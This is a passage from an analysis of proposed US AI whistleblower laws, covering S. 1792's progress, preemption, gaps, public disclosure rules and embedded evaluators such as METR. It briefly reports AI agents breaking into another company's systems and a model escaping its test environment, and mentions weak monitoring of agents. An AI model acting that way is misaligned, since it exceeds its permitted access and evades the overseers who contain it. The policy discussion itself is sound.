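It is unclear how much of her equity a fired employee would recover. The hypothetical engineer in the earlier example earned $400,000 a year and lost $2 million in shares when her company fired her. If she doesn't return to the company and a court counts only her salary for the year she was out of work, double back pay comes to $800,000, a third of the $2.4 million she lost. If the court counts the shares as pay too, it comes to $4.8 million. Gitau and colleagues cite a California case, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which the court held that stock options were not wages. A company could use that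 reasoning to argue for the lower figure, although the bill's provision for other damages might cover the shares.

### Where the bills stand

Whistleblower laws used to be seen as a Democratic, pro-labour cause. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* attributes the Republican interest partly to distrust of large technology companies and partly to publicity about OpenAI's exit agreements. Senator Chris Coons, the leading Democratic sponsor, said companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee published a letter of support from 22 organisations, including Psst and The Signals Network.

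The bill has made little progress despite this support. The page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on PolicySoup, a bill-tracking site, lists S. 1792 as still in the Senate committee that handles labour matters. The bill also has many competitors. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, so members often try to attach unrelated measures to it. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment, no. 6115, as nearly identical to S. 1792. They say it improves on S. 1792 by adding contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

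Filing an amendment doesn't put it in the bill. The Congressional Record for 24 June lists dozens of other amendments to the same bill, each "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate may take it up later. On 8 December the two chambers released versions of the defence bill that still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said its text drew on the bill it had approved on 16 June and the one the House had passed on 22 July. It mentioned no version passed by the full Senate, so the amendment probably never got a vote there. Negotiators can still add a measure that has had no vote, so the whistleblower protections could still become law as part of the defence bill.

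The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will die. Grassley and Obernolte, or new sponsors, would have to reintroduce S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 under new numbers, and the committees would start over. Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. That should help a bill with sponsors from both parties, although it would still need the president's signature.

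### The Great American AI Act and preemption

Sayidali and colleagues describe the Great American AI Act as a sweeping bipartisan draft that includes whistleblower protections. Like S. 1792, it would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers and keep their retaliation claims out of forced arbitration. But Sayidali and colleagues call it a step forward only "to an extent" and consider S. 1792 the strongest of the three proposals. The Act was still a draft in August 2026, so its sponsors may introduce it in the new Congress.

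A broad federal AI law could preempt, or override, state laws. S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so California's and New York's protections would continue alongside it. But some members of Congress want national AI rules to replace the states' rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but supporters of preemption did not give up. A coalition letter published that December by Transparency International U.S. (2025) argued that preemption would worsen the harms that state laws are meant to prevent and leave AI without safety standards, since Congress had set none.

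Preemption could hurt whistleblowers even if Congress left every whistleblower statute alone. Suppose a federal law overrides state rules on the safety of AI models but not general employment law. Section 1102.5 would still protect an engineer in San Francisco who reported illegal conduct. But breaking a promise in her company's safety framework is illegal only because of SB 53, so if SB 53 were overridden, she would no longer have a violation to report when the company broke one. An engineer in New York would lose less, because Labor Law 740 also protects warnings about dangers when no law has been broken.

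S. 1792 could replace much of what the Californian lost, but only if Congress passed it in the same package. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws as well as federal ones, but that would help only while the state laws existed.

New federal duties would have the opposite effect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding rules on containing AI models to another broad bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If Congress made containment a legal duty, an employee could report a badly isolated test under S. 1792 as a violation of federal law, without having to argue about how dangerous it was.

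### Three gaps in the proposals

Sayidali and colleagues support these bills, but they find the same three gaps in all of them.

One is that the bills help only people who have already spoken. A company couldn't enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but it could still ask employees to sign agreements that seem to forbid such reports. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found in March 2026 that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Sayidali and colleagues would ban the agreements themselves, copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues acknowledge that companies keep writing such contracts, so a ban alone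 may not be enough. S. 1792 could also require companies to tell employees about their rights, as SB 53 does.

S. 1792 also wouldn't protect many of the outside researchers and organisations that test AI models, because they receive no money from the developer and it wouldn't count as their employer. The developer could respond to an unwelcome finding by closing their accounts. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would cover an evaluator's staff but not an academic who tests a public chatbot. It would also make it harder for a company to end a bad partnership, because an evaluator who had recently reported something could claim that the cancellation was retaliation.

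The remaining gap in S. 1792 is that it doesn't mention equity. Adding a sentence that lists loss of equity as retaliation would settle most of the uncertainty. That sentence should also cover exclusion from company-run share sales, which OpenAI once threatened.

Gitau and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, propose further changes. The table compares their main amendments with the bill.

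| | S. 1792 as introduced | Gitau and colleagues' amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | A failure to respond appropriately to a danger | The danger alone |
| Violations of law | Federal law | State AI law too |
| Outside evaluators' staff | Not protected against the developer | Protected if they have access under a written agreement |
| Timing | No presumption | Retaliation presumed if the employer acts within 90 days, unless it shows otherwise |
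| Visas | Not mentioned | Withdrawing sponsorship can be retaliation, and the worker may get permission to stay and work for up to two years |
| Fine for retaliation | None | Up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation |
| Prison for managers | None | Up to one year, or five in serious cases |
| Telling the public | Not protected | Protected under certain conditions |

The visa amendment probably deserves more attention than it gets. It would let a foreign worker stay in the country if she filed a complaint and had credible evidence of retaliation, without having to win her case first.

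### Objections to the bill, and the question of awards

Charlie Bullock of LawAI said on the Lawfare podcast episode *A Right to Warn* that he could not see S. 1792 as a gift to industry and that at most it "doesn't go far enough". An employer could object that the bill already goes quite far. It covers every business that uses AI, so a bank clerk who thinks a loan program is dangerous could bring a federal complaint, although the sponsors were mainly worried about technology companies. Courts also have little experience applying the danger standard outside government.

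Reports to Congress could also expose sensitive information, because an employee could send it to any of the 535 voting members, whose offices vary a good deal in how well they protect it. A secure reporting address at one committee would be better than removing Congress from the list, because the lawmakers who would write new rules need to hear about problems too.

These objections are better reasons to amend the bill than to reject it. Congress has passed many whistleblower laws for particular industries, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places S. 1792 among them. The proposed penalties are harder to defend. A company with $400 billion in revenue could owe $4 billion for one retaliatory dismissal, even if AI was a small part of its business. The threat of prison might also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever complained.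 The draft limits this risk by requiring proof of a knowing and wilful intent to retaliate, which would probably make prosecutions rare.

S. 1792 contains no financial award for whistleblowers. Copying the SEC's programme would be difficult, because the SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, and S. 1792 creates no penalties. Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine for retaliation, but a share of it would not reward an employee whose company listened and fixed the problem. To reward warnings themselves, Congress would first have to fine companies for dangerous conduct or set aside money for awards.

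Gitau and colleagues also raise the possibility of accelerated vesting, in which an employee who won her case would receive her remaining shares at once. For senior researchers, this could be worth more than most SEC awards. It would not help contractors without equity, who often have less money to fall back on. A fixed payment would be fairer, but an agency would need to tell good warnings from bad ones, and the laboratory experiments on false reports suggest that such schemes go wrong at this step.

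### Reporters and outside safety groups

Federal civil servants are already protected when they take a concern directly to the public, and one of them used that protection in a case about a danger to the public. Most private-sector laws don't offer it, but Gitau and colleagues overstate the point when they write that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

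In July 2003 the government warned air marshals, the armed officers who guard US flights, about a possible hijacking plot. Days later it cancelled their overnight missions from Las Vegas, apparently to save on hotels. Robert MacLean, a marshal, complained to his supervisor and to the department's inspector general, without success. He then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested when the story came out, and the agency reversed its decision within a day. It fired him in 2006, after learning that he was the source. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the whistleblower law could protect him, because he had broken an agency regulation, not a statute. The government argued that revealing which flights had no marshals could get people killed. The justices took that concern seriously but said that forbidding such disclosures was up to Congress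 or the president.

His case shows that a reporter can sometimes get a danger fixed much faster than officials do. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring say their warnings to superiors also had no effect. A regulator might have done little better. Few officials can judge a safety test of an advanced model, and an agency may need weeks to find someone who can, during which the company would not delay its launch. An evaluation group such as METR could understand the problem in an afternoon.

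But MacLean disclosed a staffing decision, which the agency could reverse, whereas an AI company can't take back the design of its best model once a competitor has read it. Telling a safety group in confidence reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A small nonprofit usually can't defend itself against a foreign intelligence service as well as a large company can, and a spy could pose as a reporter or a safety researcher. Some warnings could also be dangerous in themselves, since a detailed account of how a model broke out of its test environment might teach someone else how to do it.

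The risk of a mistaken disclosure grows with the number of people who know a secret. Suppose 200 employees know the same one, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear it. If they all judge independently, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of them will publish it. Fear of dismissal now prevents some of these mistakes, but it also prevents justified disclosures, and a law can't easily remove that fear for justified disclosures without also removing it for mistaken ones.

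Still, people can often describe a danger without revealing how a model works. Statements such as "the company cut the test from six weeks to one" or "nobody is watching the agents at night" would help a competitor very little. In their 2024 letter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees accepted that whistleblowers should reveal no more than necessary. A law could protect statements about risks and the company's response to them, but not disclosures of model designs, attack methods or weights to anyone outside government. Employees would sometimes misjudge the boundary, so the law would need a reasonable-belief test there too.

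The two kinds of recipient call for different rules. Reporters aim to publish and have no duty to protect a company's secrets. Evaluators can promise confidentiality and may already know much of the background, so reporting to them privately is less risky. But they may also depend on the developer for access, compete with it for staff, or favour a particular policy. If any organisation that called itself a safety group qualified to receive reports, employees could choose one that already agreed with them.

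Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside AI safety groups. This is persuasive for groups the employee picks herself, but less so for organisations a government has approved. A regulator could keep a short list of evaluators that met security standards, promised not to publish technical details and agreed to pass serious warnings to officials. The law could then protect confidential reports to them. The main weakness is that whoever controlled the list could leave off the harshest critics.

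### Protection when other channels fail

Gitau and colleagues propose a middle position for public disclosures. The law would protect employees who first reported inside the company or to the authorities and saw no adequate action within a reasonable time. It would also protect employees who reasonably believed that the danger was serious and imminent, or that using other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Disclosures of classified information would remain unprotected. The European Union has a similar rule, but it covers only breaches of EU law.

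The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring would probably have met the first condition, because they had written to top executives months before the *New York Times* published their story. An employee who posted a model's design online the day after her first complaint would meet none of the conditions, unless the danger was grave and imminent.

An employee has to guess how a judge will apply the conditions years later. She may not know what the company did after she complained, and "a reasonable time" could mean two weeks if a launch is near or six months if it is distant. A fixed deadline would help. The law could, for instance, let her take her complaint outside the company if it had not answered within 30 days, or within five days when a risky test or release was about to begin. Companies would probably reply faster too, which would make public disclosures less common.

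Allowing people to go public only as a last resort seems the best available compromise, provided that officials are easy to reach. Requiring employees to try a regulator first mostly adds delay if no regulator can understand their reports. Congress could start with S. 1792's list of official recipients, add approved evaluators, and protect disclosures to the press only when those channels have failed or there is no time to use them.

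### How far evaluators can replace whistleblowers

Companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them, which could reduce the need for employees to take the risks of whistleblowing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff much the same access as an employee. It compared them with bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

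METR's first results show the value and limits of this arrangement. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It also said that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration. An employee who said this publicly could have lost her job. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it.

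OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could make a report useless if it warns about a release due the following week, though it matters little for a study of long-term trends.

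The comparison with bank examiners makes the AI companies look a little more closely supervised than they are. A bank can't send its examiners away, while METR and the others have access only because the developers agreed to it. Bank examiners may also lack protection themselves. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, said the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften her criticism of Goldman's rules on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied it. A judge dismissed her lawsuit, partly because the guidance she said Goldman had ignored was not a law or regulation. An evaluator's employee who reports that an AI company ignored nonbinding guidance could be unprotected for the same reason.

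Evaluators also need insiders to tell them where to look. Six people can't read every message at a company with thousands of employees, and they may not know that a team has dropped a test from its plan. If staff are afraid to speak to them, the evaluators will mostly see what managers choose to show. This is a real concern after OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, even though OpenAI disputes his account.

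Companies could simply state in writing that any employee may raise any safety concern with an embedded evaluator, in private and without a manager's approval. These conversations would then no longer be leaks. S. 1792 might also protect them, since the bill covers reports to someone "working for the employer" who can investigate. But a group that takes no money from the developer, in order to stay independent, might not count as working for it. Congress could fix this by naming embedded evaluators as permitted recipients of these reports.

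The White House is promoting a different kind of outsider, an auditor hired by the AI company. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

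Auditors usually check whether a company follows its own procedures, while evaluators such as METR examine the models and the claims made about them. An auditor could find out whether a company answered every safety complaint on time, or how many people it had dismissed after they complained. No AI company now publishes this information. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, as in accounting, where auditors exposed fewer of the large frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied than employees did. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may have to hire their auditors a month before those standards exist.
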